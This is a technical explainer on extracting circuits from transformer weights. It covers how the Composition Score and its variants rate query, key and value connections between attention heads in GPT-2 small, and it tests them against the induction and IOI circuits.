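# Extracting circuits from transformer weights: scoring connections between attention heads and choosing the threshold

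## Attention heads and the three ways they connect

A transformer is the neural network design behind most current language models. It reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), keeps a vector for each token position, and updates those vectors layer by layer. After the final layer, it uses the vector at the last position to predict the next token. In each layer, attention heads move information between positions, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Most published tests of the methods described here use GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

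Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out which algorithms a trained network's weights carry out. Heads in later layers often depend on heads in earlier ones, so much of the work is finding out which heads feed which. Researchers usually do this by running the model on chosen sentences and intervening in its computation. Another method takes less computation and uses only the weights, which determine how strongly one head's output could affect another head. A few matrix products give this strength without running the model. Calculating it for every pair of heads and discarding the weak links leaves a graph, which may or may not contain the circuits the model uses.

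### The residual stream

In GPT-2 small the vector at each position has 768 entries. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this running vector, the residual stream, as a communication channel between layers. No layer overwrites it. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result, so the vector that a later layer receives at position $i$ is exactly a sum:

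$$x_i = e_i + p_i + \sum_{c} \Delta_c(i)$$

Here $e_i$ is the embedding of the token (the vector that represents it), $p_i$ is the embedding of its position, and $\Delta_c(i)$ is the vector that an earlier component $c$ (a head or an MLP) added. A component "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by a weight matrix and "writes" to it by adding a vector.

Because the stream is a sum, we can isolate one term and study what a later component does with it. The output of a head in layer 3 is still present in layer 9 unless a component in between adds a vector that cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do this. Layer normalisation complicates the analysis because it rescales the vector before every read. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, absorbs the fixed part of this step into the weights, which leaves one input-dependent number per position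 that multiplies the whole vector. The formulas below omit this number and the bias terms.

### One head as two matrices

Textbooks describe an attention layer as stacking the results of its heads and multiplying them by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues split that matrix into one block per head and point out that the product equals the sum of each head's result multiplied by its own block. The heads in a layer therefore work in parallel, each adding its own vector to the residual stream, and one can study each head alone.

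A head in GPT-2 small has four weight matrices. Three of them, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, are $64 \times 768$ and turn a stream vector into a query, a key and a value of 64 numbers each. At position $i$, the head takes the dot product of its query with the key of every position $k$ up to and including $i$. A softmax turns these scores into attention weights $A_{ik}$ that sum to one. The head averages the values with those weights, and the fourth matrix, $W_O$, which is $768 \times 64$, maps the average to a vector that is added to the stream.

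Up to a constant divisor, the score is

$$(W_Q x_i)^T (W_K x_k) = x_i^T \, W_Q^T W_K \, x_k$$

so the query and key matrices only ever act as a product. The same holds for the value and output matrices. Two matrices are then enough to describe the head:

$$W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K \qquad\qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

The QK matrix determines where the head attends, and the OV matrix determines what it writes once it attends. Both are 768 × 768 but have a rank of at most 64, so each responds to at most 64 independent directions of the stream.

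This report treats vectors as columns, so matrices multiply them from the left. Some papers store $W_Q$ and $W_K$ in the transposed shape and write the same QK matrix as $W_Q W_K^T$. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) note in *Talking Heads* that TransformerLens, a software library common in this field, multiplies from the right, so their OV matrix is really a VO matrix in code. The choice of convention doesn't change the results, but anyone who copies a formula from one paper into another's code has to check which convention each uses.

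### What happens when one head's output enters another

Take a head $w$ in an earlier layer and a head $r$ in a later one. Let $m_i$ be the attention-weighted average of the stream vectors that head $w$ picks up for position $i$. The head then adds $W_{OV}^w m_i$ to the stream there. The stream that head $r$ receives is $x_i = u_i + W_{OV}^w m_i$, where $u_i$ is everything that came from elsewhere. Putting this into the attention score of head $r$ gives four terms:

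$$x_i^T W_{QK}^r x_k = u_i^T W_{QK}^r u_k + u_i^T W_{QK}^r W_{OV}^w m_k + m_i^T (W_{OV}^w)^T W_{QK}^r u_k + m_i^T (W_{OV}^w)^T W_{QK}^r W_{OV}^w m_k$$

The term with $u$ on both sides does not involve head $w$. In the term that ends in $W_{QK}^r W_{OV}^w m_k$, the earlier head contributes to the key at position $k$. In the term that begins with $m_i^T$ and ends with $u_k$, it contributes to the query at position $i$. This query term is a scalar, so it equals its transpose, $u_k^T (W_{QK}^r)^T W_{OV}^w m_i$, which places the two heads' matrices side by side in the same order as in the key term. In the last term, head $w$ contributes to both the query and the key. Wang proves that the two one-sided connections bound this term, so it adds no independent channel.

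The value connection is simpler. When head $r$ attends to position $k$, it writes $W_{OV}^r x_k$ scaled by the attention weight, and $W_{OV}^r x_k$ contains the term $W_{OV}^r W_{OV}^w m_k$.

| Connection | Matrix product | What the earlier head changes |
|---|---|---|
| Query | $(W_{QK}^r)^T W_{OV}^w$ | Where the later head attends from the position that received the earlier head's output |
| Key | $W_{QK}^r W_{OV}^w$ | How strongly the later head attends to the position that received the earlier head's output |
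| Value | $W_{OV}^r W_{OV}^w$ | What the later head moves when it attends to that position |

Elhage and colleagues named these Q-, K- and V-composition. The definitions also apply to models that don't write from left to right. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) applies them to masked diffusion language models, which fill in blanked-out tokens.

In a value connection, head $r$ moves information that head $w$ has already moved, so the pair behaves like one extra head with the attention pattern $A^r A^w$ and the OV matrix $W_{OV}^r W_{OV}^w$. Elhage and colleagues call this a virtual attention head. In the two-layer model they analyzed, removing the contribution of all virtual heads changed the loss only slightly, though they suspected that larger models use them more. Query and key connections do not reduce to an extra head, because they act on the attention pattern itself and pass through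 the softmax.

A large product means that the later head reads from directions the earlier head writes to. The Composition Score measures this by dividing the size of the product by the sizes of its two factors. Each head uses at most 64 of the 768 directions, so two heads can easily avoid overlapping, but all 144 heads would need 9,216 directions to do so. Some overlap between unrelated heads is therefore unavoidable, and a product above zero is not by itself evidence of a learned connection.

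### The induction circuit

The simplest known circuit that depends on such a connection continues a repeated sequence. Suppose a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later has "Ada" again, with each name being one token. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies information forward, so the residual stream at "Lovelace" now includes the information that the preceding token was "Ada". An induction head in a later layer uses this information to compute its keys. At the second "Ada", its query matches the key at "Lovelace", so the head attends there, and its OV matrix raises the probability of "Lovelace" as the next token.

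The link between the two heads is a key connection. Without it, the circuit would fail because a query for "Ada" would match the earlier "Ada" itself, one position too soon. Elhage and colleagues found the circuit in small models with attention layers only. The heads worked even on random tokens repeated in the same order, where ordinary word statistics don't help. After they later corrected a software error in their calculation of connection strengths, the key connection from the previous-token head was still there, but two of the induction heads turned out to depend also on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The circuit therefore needs at least two heads, and trained models may use more.

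Later work fits this account. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, trained two-layer models in which previous-token heads formed before induction heads, as expected if induction heads need them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that in the Pythia family of open models, heads with the induction attention pattern have stronger key connections to earlier previous-token heads than other heads in the same layers do. That comparison uses averages over groups of heads, so it does not show that the true partner of a given induction head would stand out in a list of all pairs.

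### The IOI circuit

The other standard test case, indirect object identification (IOI), is larger. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small continues a text like "After Mary and John went to the park, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences. The study traced this behavior to 26 heads in seven classes. In the usual notation, 4.11 is head 11 of layer 4, with both numbers counted from zero.

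| Class | Heads | Main connection onward |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Key connection to induction heads |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Value connection to S-inhibition heads |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Value connection to S-inhibition heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Query connection to name-mover heads |
| Name-mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Directly to the output |
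| Negative name-mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Directly to the output, against the right name |
| Backup name-mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Directly to the output, mostly when the name-movers are absent |

At the second "John", the duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write into the residual stream that the name has occurred before, and where. The induction heads produce the same kind of signal indirectly: they attend to the token just after the first "John", which they can match only because a previous-token head has recorded "John" there. At the final word "to", the S-inhibition heads (S is for "subject") attend to the second "John" and move this signal to the end of the sentence. This is a value connection, because what they move depends on what the earlier heads wrote. The name-mover heads form their queries at the end of the sentence, where the signal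 lowers their attention to "John", so they attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

Induction heads here supply a position pointer that other heads use, whereas in the previous "Ada Lovelace" example they copy a token to the output. Both jobs rely on the same key connection, which is one reason the purpose of an edge between two heads can't be determined from the edge alone.

Wang and colleagues found the connections by running the model, using a method they call path patching. To test whether head $w$ matters to the queries of head $r$, they replace the output of $w$ with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names, hold every other head at its original value, and record the resulting queries of $r$. They then run the original sentence again with only those queries changed. If the model's preference for "Mary" drops, the connection matters for the task. The table lists only the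 connection types with the main effects. The S-inhibition heads, for example, also receive some input through their keys, mostly from the less clear-cut heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9.

Later papers test their methods against this circuit, so its gaps matter. When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the other attention heads with their averages (mean ablation) and left the MLPs working, the circuit kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. Removing all three name-mover heads reduced that preference by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. A targeted search also found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, so the circuit leaves out some of what the model uses for this task. An edge that scores high on the weights but is missing from the circuit could therefore be a false positive or something the study missed.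 For lack of time, the study also didn't check the induction heads' key connection in the weights, so a weight-based score for that connection adds to the evidence from path patching.

### How many edges there are

Heads in the same layer work in parallel and cannot receive each other's output, so an edge always runs from an earlier layer to a later one. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, which gives 66 pairs of layers with 12 × 12 = 144 pairs of heads each, or 9,504 ordered pairs of heads in total. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) ranks all 9,504 by score. Each pair can connect in three ways, so the model has 28,512 possible edges.

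The IOI circuit uses very few of these edges. If every head in one class fed every head in the next, the links in the table from the previous-token heads up to the name-mover heads would make up 48 edges, fewer than two in a thousand. A scoring rule that wrongly passes 1% of all edges would add about 285 false ones to those 48.

The number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of heads. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads, an ordinary size for an open model of several billion parameters, has 496 pairs of layers, 507,904 pairs of heads and about 1.5 million typed edges. A computer can still score them all easily, but they are hard for a person to read through. MLP neurons add far more connections. With neurons and embeddings included, Wang counts 630 million candidate connections in GPT-2 small alone.

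### From a graph to a circuit

Wang and colleagues treat the model as a graph whose nodes are its parts (heads, MLPs, embeddings) and whose edges are the interactions between them. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour, such as completing the IOI sentences. A set of strongly connected heads is a subgraph, but it is a circuit only if it produces a behaviour that one can name and test.

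*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) notes that the earliest definition of a circuit used features (meaningful directions in the network's internal space) as nodes, and that whole heads and MLPs became a common choice later. Heads are convenient because each has its own matrices, but they may be the wrong unit. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) breaks the weights of an attention layer into learned pieces without regard to head boundaries, and none of the query or key pieces is entirely within one head. The paper treats this as only weak evidence that some computations are spread over several heads, because a piece can have weight in a head without doing anything there. If so, some real connections run between groups of heads, and scoring single pairs would divide each of these connections among many weak edges.

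A graph built from weights differs from one built from runs of the model. Wang describes the first as the channels that the weights permit and the second as the traffic on particular inputs. The matrix product for heads 8.6 and 9.9 is the same for every sentence, and it shows that 9.9 can take 8.6's output into its queries. Yamagiwa and colleagues point out that it does not show at which token this happens. In the IOI task, the connection acts at the final token. The product also does not show whether the earlier head has anything to pass on. An induction head that finds no repetition attends to the first token of the text and does almost nothing, but its outgoing edges keep their full scores.

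Path patching and automated methods such as ACDC have the opposite limits, because they show which connections carry an effect on the chosen sentences but not on other text. They may also define a connection differently. The paths that Wang and colleagues patched could run through the MLPs between two heads, whereas the products in the table of connections cover only the straight path through the residual stream. An edge can therefore appear in one kind of graph and not the other even when both are correct. The weights alone can show only that a connection is absent. If the product for a pair of heads were zero, nothing the earlier head writes could directly reach the later one through that connection on any input, apart from the common rescaling by layer normalisation. The product is rarely exactly zero in trained models, so its size has to be compared with some reference value.

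## Scoring a connection with the Composition Score

The size of the product of two heads' matrices is hard to interpret by itself because it depends on the scale of the weights as well as on how much the heads overlap. Multiplying the earlier head's output weights by ten makes the product ten times larger without changing the overlap. The Composition Score, which Elhage and colleagues introduced, removes this effect by dividing the product's size by the sizes of both heads' matrices. It is the baseline for newer measures.

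### The formula

The Frobenius norm of a matrix, written $\|\cdot\|_F$, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For an earlier head $w$ and a later head $r$, the three scores are:

$$\text{query: } \frac{\|(W_{QK}^r)^T W_{OV}^w\|_F}{\|W_{QK}^r\|_F \, \|W_{OV}^w\|_F} \qquad \text{key: } \frac{\|W_{QK}^r W_{OV}^w\|_F}{\|W_{QK}^r\|_F \, \|W_{OV}^w\|_F} \qquad \text{value: } \frac{\|W_{OV}^r W_{OV}^w\|_F}{\|W_{OV}^r\|_F \, \|W_{OV}^w\|_F}$$

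A matrix and its transpose have the same Frobenius norm, so the query and key scores for a pair of heads have the same denominator. The value score has a different denominator because it uses the later head's OV matrix.

All three scores lie between 0 and 1. Each entry of the product is the dot product of a row of the later matrix with a column of the earlier one, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its square is at most the product of their squared lengths. Summing over all rows and columns shows that the numerator cannot exceed the denominator. The score is 0 only if the later head reads nothing that the earlier head can write. It reaches 1 only if the earlier head writes a single direction and the later head reads only that direction. Heads in GPT-2 small can use up to 64 directions each, so a score far below 1 can still indicate a strong connection.

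Elhage and colleagues plotted the score after subtracting its average for random matrices of the same shapes. In their two-layer model, most heads scored well below that average.

The score has no sign, because the norm squares every entry. A key connection that raises the later head's attention and one that lowers it by the same amount get the same score. Elhage and colleagues therefore checked the sign separately for their induction heads. They expanded the key connection into a token-to-token matrix and found that its eigenvalues were overwhelmingly positive, as expected if a match between two tokens raises attention.

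### Computing the score from the thin matrices

Multiplying two 768 × 768 matrices wastes most of the work when neither has a rank above 64. Elhage and colleagues recommend keeping such matrices in factored form and splitting a chain of products at its narrowest point. For a key connection, the chain is

$$W_{QK}^r W_{OV}^w = (W_Q^r)^T \, \underbrace{W_K^r W_O^w}_{M} \, W_V^w$$

The middle part $M$ is only 64 × 64, and everything that passes from one head to the other goes through it. To get the norm of the whole chain, one can use the fact that the squared Frobenius norm of a matrix $X$ is the trace (the sum of the diagonal) of $X^T X$. Inside a trace, a factor may move from one end of a product to the other. This gives

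$$\|W_{QK}^r W_{OV}^w\|_F^2 = \mathrm{tr}\left(M^T G_Q \, M \, G_V\right), \qquad G_Q = W_Q^r (W_Q^r)^T, \quad G_V = W_V^w (W_V^w)^T$$

where every matrix is 64 × 64. The two $G$ matrices depend on one head each, so a program computes them once and reuses them for all pairs. The denominators come from the same ingredients: $\|W_{QK}\|_F^2$, for example, is the trace of $W_Q W_Q^T W_K W_K^T$. For a query connection, $W_Q^r$ and $W_K^r$ swap places. For a value connection, $W_V^r$ replaces $W_K^r$, and $W_O^r$ replaces $(W_Q^r)^T$.

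The full product takes $768^3$, or about 453 million, multiplications per edge, while the thin version takes about 3.7 million. Over all 28,512 possible edges in GPT-2 small, the thin version reduces the total from 13 trillion multiplications to 0.1 trillion, which a laptop can do in seconds.

The software error behind the first connection diagram of Elhage and colleagues came from this kind of shortcut. Traces and eigenvalues stay the same when a factor moves from one end of a product to the other, but the Frobenius norm generally does not. A two-dimensional case makes this plain:

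$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \|BA\|_F = 1, \quad \|AB\|_F = 0$$

Their library moved a factor from one end of the product to the other inside the norm. For key connections, it could compute $\|W_K^r W_O^w W_V^w (W_Q^r)^T\|_F$, which has the later head's query weights at the wrong end. For an induction head, this quantity measures how much the head builds its query from the same subspace that the previous-token head moved data into. Induction heads should do this, so the faulty diagram highlighted them and filtered out other connections. The trace formula above is correct because it moves the factor only after multiplying the chain by its own transpose. Anyone who writes a fast version can check it by comparing a few pairs with the full 768 × 768 products.

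### Strong directions count for more

The singular value decomposition shows what the score responds to. It writes a matrix as a sum of rank-1 terms, each of which reads one direction, multiplies by a strength (the singular value) and writes one direction. The directions that the terms read are perpendicular to each other, and so are the directions they write. For the two heads,

$$W^w = \sum_j \tau_j \, u_j v_j^T \qquad\qquad W^r = \sum_i \sigma_i \, a_i b_i^T$$

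so the earlier head writes direction $u_j$ with strength $\tau_j$, and the later head reads direction $b_i$ with strength $\sigma_i$. Multiplying the two sums leaves one term for each combination of $i$ and $j$:

$$W^r W^w = \sum_{i,j} \sigma_i \tau_j \cos\theta_{ij} \; a_i v_j^T$$

where $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between $b_i$ and $u_j$. The matrices $a_i v_j^T$ behave like perpendicular unit vectors, so the squared norm is the sum of the squared coefficients. Dividing by the squared norms of the two heads gives

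$$\mathrm{CS}^2 = \sum_{i,j} p_i \, q_j \cos^2\theta_{ij}, \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}, \quad q_j = \frac{\tau_j^2}{\sum_k \tau_k^2}$$

The squared score is therefore a weighted average of squared cosines over all 64 × 64 pairs of directions. Each direction is weighted by its share of its head's total squared strength.

An example with a four-dimensional residual stream shows how much the strength of a shared direction affects the score. Suppose the earlier head writes directions 1 and 2 with strengths 3 and 1, so its norm is $\sqrt{9+1} = \sqrt{10}$. One later head reads directions 1 and 3 with strength 2 each, so its norm is $\sqrt{8}$. The two heads share only direction 1, where the strengths multiply to 3 × 2 = 6, so the score is $6/\sqrt{80} \approx 0.67$. Another later head reads directions 2 and 3, also with strength 2 each. It shares only direction 2 with the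 earlier head, where the product is 1 × 2 = 2, so its score is $2/\sqrt{80} \approx 0.22$. Each later head reads one of the two directions the earlier head writes, but the first score is three times the second.

This weighting is reasonable if the earlier head receives inputs of similar size along all its directions, because it will then write more along direction 1, and a later head that reads direction 1 will receive more from it. But the weights do not show how large the inputs are, and a head's strongest direction need not be the one that matters for a given behaviour. In the IOI circuit, Merullo and colleagues measured how much more the name-mover head 9.9 attends to the right name than to the wrong one. The difference averaged about 0.7 in the intact model. It fell to 0.04 when they kept only the strongest direction of each S-inhibition head, which is the direction that the Composition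 Score for the whole head weights most. When they instead kept the direction in each head that best matched head 9.9, the difference was about 0.3.

Another difficulty is that each strength in a QK matrix belongs to a pair of directions, one on the query side and one on the key side. A key score therefore also depends on the later head's query weights, even though the earlier head's output does not pass through them.

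### A tighter denominator

A head that uses many directions cannot score 1. Suppose two heads share all 64 of their directions and use each with equal strength. No two heads could overlap more, but the formula gives $\sqrt{64}/64 = 0.125$. The original denominator is the value the numerator would reach if all of each head's weight lay along one common direction, which is impossible for such heads.

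Nick Turner and Jack Strand proposed a denominator that takes this into account. It relies on a standard inequality for singular values:

$$\|W^r W^w\|_F^2 \le \sum_i \sigma_i^2 \, \tau_i^2$$

with both lists of strengths sorted from largest to smallest. The square root of the right-hand side replaces the product of the two norms. The score can now reach 1 for heads of any rank, provided that they use the same directions and rank them in the same order of strength. The two heads that share 64 equal directions move from 0.125 to 1.

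The earlier head from the four-dimensional example, with two more later heads added, shows what changes:

| Later head reads | Directions shared | Original score | With tighter denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3, strength 2 each | 1 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| 2 and 3, strength 2 each | 1 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| 1 and 2, strength 2 each | 2 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Only 1, strength 2 | 1 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

Under the original formula, the head that reads only direction 1 scores well above the head that reads everything the earlier head writes. The tighter denominator removes this penalty for spreading weight over several directions, but the score still favors strong directions. The first head in the table still scores three times as high as the second. The numerator is the same in both versions, so the ratio between the scores of any two later heads with the same list of strengths doesn't change.

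Computing the new denominator requires the singular values of every head, but the program can get them from one small decomposition per matrix and reuse them for all pairs. The main drawback is that scores are harder to compare, because the value expected by chance now differs from pair to pair, whereas under the original denominator it depends only on the width of the stream. Merullo et al. and Yamagiwa et al. both kept the original denominator, so their criticisms apply to that version.

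### Folding layer normalisation into the weights

So far the formulas have treated $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ as the matrices that read the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, layer normalisation comes first. It subtracts the mean of the vector's 768 entries, divides by their standard deviation $s$, multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. Subtracting the mean is a fixed linear step, multiplication by a matrix $C$ that removes the one direction in which all entries are equal. If $\gamma$ holds the gains and $\beta$ the biases, the key at position $k$ is

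$$W_K \, \mathrm{LN}(x_k) = \frac{1}{s_k} \, W_K \, \mathrm{diag}(\gamma) \, C \, x_k + W_K \beta$$

The matrix that reads the residual stream is $W_K \, \mathrm{diag}(\gamma) \, C$. Folding means replacing $W_K$ with this product, and $W_Q$ and $W_V$ with the corresponding products, before computing anything else. The term with $\beta$ is constant, so earlier heads cannot influence it.

Without this step, the score is computed from a matrix that the model never applies to the stream. In the example of the later head that reads directions 1 and 3 with strength 2 each, if these directions are single entries of the vector with gains of 0.5 and 2, the head in fact reads them with strengths 1 and 4, ignoring the mean subtraction. Its score for a value connection with the same earlier head falls from 0.67 to $3/\sqrt{170} \approx 0.23$. The earlier head's matrix changes too, because its value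 weights also read through a layer normalisation, and folding that in can change both the directions the head writes and their strengths.

The output weights need a similar correction. Every later layer subtracts the mean from its input, so any part of a head's output along the direction of equal entries has no effect. Centring replaces $W_O$ with $C W_O$, which removes this part by subtracting each column's mean from that column. Once the reading matrices contain $C$, centring leaves the numerator of the score unchanged, because applying $C$ twice is the same as applying it once, but it removes the part with no effect from the denominator. If half of the squared norm of a head's $W_O$ lay along this direction, all the head's outgoing scores would be about 30% too low without centring.

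The TransformerLens library can apply both steps when it loads a model. Scores from raw weights are the wrong ones to use, because the preprocessing brings the matrices closer to what the heads respond to without changing the model's predictions. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that this kind of preprocessing changed the Composition Scores substantially, which they count against the score. As a result, two papers can report different values for the same pair of heads in the same model.

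Yamagiwa and colleagues also raise a more general objection. Inserting any invertible matrix $A$ and its inverse between the two heads, $W^r A A^{-1} W^w$, leaves the product and therefore the numerator unchanged. But the norms of $W^r A$ and $A^{-1} W^w$ usually differ from those of $W^r$ and $W^w$, so the score changes. This is a serious problem in a model without layer normalisation, because one could stretch the residual stream along any direction, adjust all the weights to compensate, and get different scores from a model that behaves identically. There is less freedom in GPT-2 small because the division by $s$ depends on the length of the centred vector, so stretching only some directions would change the model's behaviour. With the gains folded in, the stream can still be rotated or rescaled as a whole, but neither affects the score.

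The number $s$ is not part of the weights, and Elhage and colleagues point out that it makes paths through different layers hard to compare. An edge into layer 5 and an edge into layer 11 can have equal scores even though layer 11 divides the earlier head's output by a much larger number.

### Comparing scores across a whole model

Setting a threshold means comparing thousands of pairs, which the normalisation complicates. Dividing by the norms removes the overall size of each head, so a head can score as high as one that writes ten times as much in the same directions. The formula also ignores the distance between layers, so a head in layer 0 and a head in layer 11 score the same as two heads in adjacent layers with the same matrices. More components sit between the distant pair and could cancel the earlier head's output, so a high score between distant layers may overstate the connection.

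Yamagiwa and colleagues observed that the Frobenius norms of the QK and OV matrices vary from layer to layer, and that value scores tend to fall as the denominator grows. Size alone can't explain the fall, because multiplying all of a head's weights by the same factor would scale the numerator and denominator equally and leave the score unchanged. The pattern suggests that heads with large norms have much of their extra weight in directions that their partners do not share. Whatever the cause, a single cut-off for the whole model will favour some layers over others.

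Even in small models, the score can be low for known connections. Yamagiwa and colleagues computed it for a two-layer attention-only model in which they had identified two previous-token heads and a leading induction head. Key connections from both previous-token heads should have high scores, but only one did, and many other pairs also had fairly high scores.

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) compared the Composition Score with a more thorough set of ablations. The researchers used a model with two attention layers of eight heads each and a residual stream of width 64. They trained it on short sequences of two images with arbitrary labels, followed by a third image of the same kind as one of the first two. The model could reliably give the third image's label only by looking back through the sequence. To find which first-layer heads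 fed which second-layer heads, they switched off all but one head in each layer and measured the remaining accuracy. They could hold the second layer's values fixed to isolate effects on attention, or hold its attention patterns fixed to isolate effects on values. With the values fixed, the strongest pair of heads reached 90% accuracy on its own, compared with 50% for guessing between the two labels.

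Three previous-token heads in the first layer fed several induction heads in the second. The Composition Score picked out the main connections, including those through the keys from the most important previous-token head to two induction heads, and the strongest connection through the values. Its other results were "way noisier" than the ablations, and Singh and colleagues advise using ablations instead.

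Some of that noise may come from the test. When Singh and colleagues removed one first-layer head at a time, only one previous-token head seemed to matter, because the others could stand in for it. That simpler ablation would have made high scores for the other two look like errors. The small model probably also adds noise, since unrelated directions overlap more in a 64-dimensional stream than in a 768-dimensional one.

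Singh and colleagues also used a different formula, which multiplies the earlier head's $W_O$ directly by the later head's $W_Q$, $W_K$ or $W_V$ and divides by the norms of both matrices. This is more practical for models with rotary position embeddings, including theirs and many newer language models. Such models rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on position, so no single QK matrix describes a head. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their own method and suggest scoring the query and key matrices separately, though they did not try it.

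The drawback of the thin version is that it depends on how the OV matrix is factored into $W_O$ and $W_V$. Multiplying $W_O$ by any invertible 64 × 64 matrix and $W_V$ by its inverse doesn't change the OV matrix, what the head does, or the original score, but it changes the thin score.

Merullo and colleagues cite Singh and colleagues for the claim that the score is very noisy on larger models, but Singh and colleagues studied a model far smaller than GPT-2 small. Merullo and colleagues' own evidence comes from GPT-2 small, where they looked at pairs that the IOI study had linked, such as the value connection from the duplicate-token head 3.0 to the S-inhibition head 7.9 and the query connection from 7.9 to the name-mover head 9.9. These pairs did not reliably score higher than pairs with random heads. The demonstration is a brief one, based on a map of the scores around head 7.9 that they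 judged by eye. Some of the heads that outscored the known partners may have real connections that serve other behaviours. Still, a rule that keeps the highest scores would have missed parts of the best-studied circuit in the model.

The weighted average explains how this can happen. Suppose two heads use all 64 directions with equal strength, share one direction exactly and are otherwise unrelated. The shared direction adds 1/4,096 to the squared score, while accidental overlap among the other directions adds about 1/768, more than five times as much. The shared direction therefore raises the score only from about 0.036 to 0.039, a difference that uneven strengths or a drift in norms could easily hide. If heads communicate through one or two directions, as Merullo and colleagues later argued, a score for the whole matrix averages that signal with thousands of unrelated pairs of directions.

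## Scoring single directions and shared subspaces

Two changes to the Composition Score address this problem. Merullo and colleagues split a head into its separate directions and score each one. Yamagiwa and colleagues score the whole head but ignore the strengths of its directions, measuring only how much the directions one head writes overlap with the directions another head reads.

### The score of one component

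The singular value decomposition splits the earlier head's OV matrix into a sum of 64 rank-1 terms $\tau_j u_j v_j^T$. Merullo and colleagues call each term a component and treat it as a small head of its own. They number components from zero, strongest first, so 8.6.2 is the third strongest component of head 8.6.

Let $M$ be the later head's matrix for the connection in question: $(W_{QK}^r)^T$ for a query connection, $W_{QK}^r$ for a key connection and $W_{OV}^r$ for a value connection. The Frobenius norm of an outer product $xy^T$ is the length of $x$ times the length of $y$, and $v$ has length 1, so putting one component into the Composition Score gives

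$$s = \frac{\|M \, \tau u v^T\|_F}{\|M\|_F \, \|\tau u v^T\|_F} = \frac{\tau \, \|Mu\|}{\|M\|_F \, \tau} = \frac{\|Mu\|}{\|M\|_F}$$

The strength $\tau$ and the direction $v$ that the component reads both cancel, so the score depends only on the direction the component writes. A component that contributes almost nothing to its head's output therefore gets the same score as the head's strongest component would if it wrote in the same direction.

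Expanding $M$ into its own singular directions shows what range to expect:

$$s^2 = \sum_i p_i \cos^2\theta_i$$

where $\theta_i$ is the angle between $u$ and the $i$-th direction the later head reads, and $p_i$ is that direction's share of the later head's squared strength. For a random $u$ in a 768-dimensional stream, each squared cosine averages 1/768, which puts the chance level at about $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.036$. The score peaks when $u$ coincides with the later head's strongest reading direction, where it equals $\sqrt{p_1}$. That ceiling differs from head to head. If the later head reads 64 directions with equal strength, no component can score above 0.125. A score of 0.30 is possible only if the later head's strongest direction carries at least 9% of its squared strength.

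These scores take little more computation than the whole-head score. If the columns of $U$ are the 64 directions the earlier head writes to, the 64 component scores are the lengths of the columns of $MU$ divided by $\|M\|_F$.

### How a whole head hides one component

For the whole head, the squared score was the weighted average $\sum_{i,j} p_i \, q_j \cos^2\theta_{ij}$. For a fixed $j$, the sum over $i$ is the squared score of component $j$, so

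$$\mathrm{CS}^2 = \sum_j q_j \, s_j^2$$

The squared score of a whole head is the average of its squared component scores, each weighted by the component's share of the head's squared strength.

Suppose an earlier head has 64 components of equal strength. One of them scores 0.30 with a later head, more than eight times the chance level, and the other 63 are unrelated to it and score 0.036. Then

$$\mathrm{CS} = \sqrt{\frac{0.30^2 + 63 \times 0.036^2}{64}} \approx 0.052$$

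The whole head scores less than 1.5 times the chance level, even though it contains a component that the later head reads strongly.

When a head's components differ in strength, the whole-head score depends on how strong the high-scoring component is. If the component that scores 0.30 holds 20% of the head's squared strength, the whole head scores about 0.14, well above chance, but if it holds only 0.2%, the whole head scores 0.038, which is close to chance. The whole-head score is a fair guide only when a head communicates through its strong directions.

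### The components that stand out in GPT-2 small

Merullo and colleagues tested whether real heads communicate through weak or strong directions, using one known connection of each type from the IOI circuit. For the query connection, they scored the components of the four S-inhibition heads against name-mover head 9.9. Component 8.6.2 scored five standard deviations above the average for head 8.6, and far above the score of the whole head. A single component also dominated in each of the other S-inhibition heads.

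Five standard deviations above the mean is high for the largest of 64 values. If the values were normally distributed, the largest would typically be only about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. The maximum possible for any 64 values is about 7.9, if the mean and standard deviation include the outlier itself.

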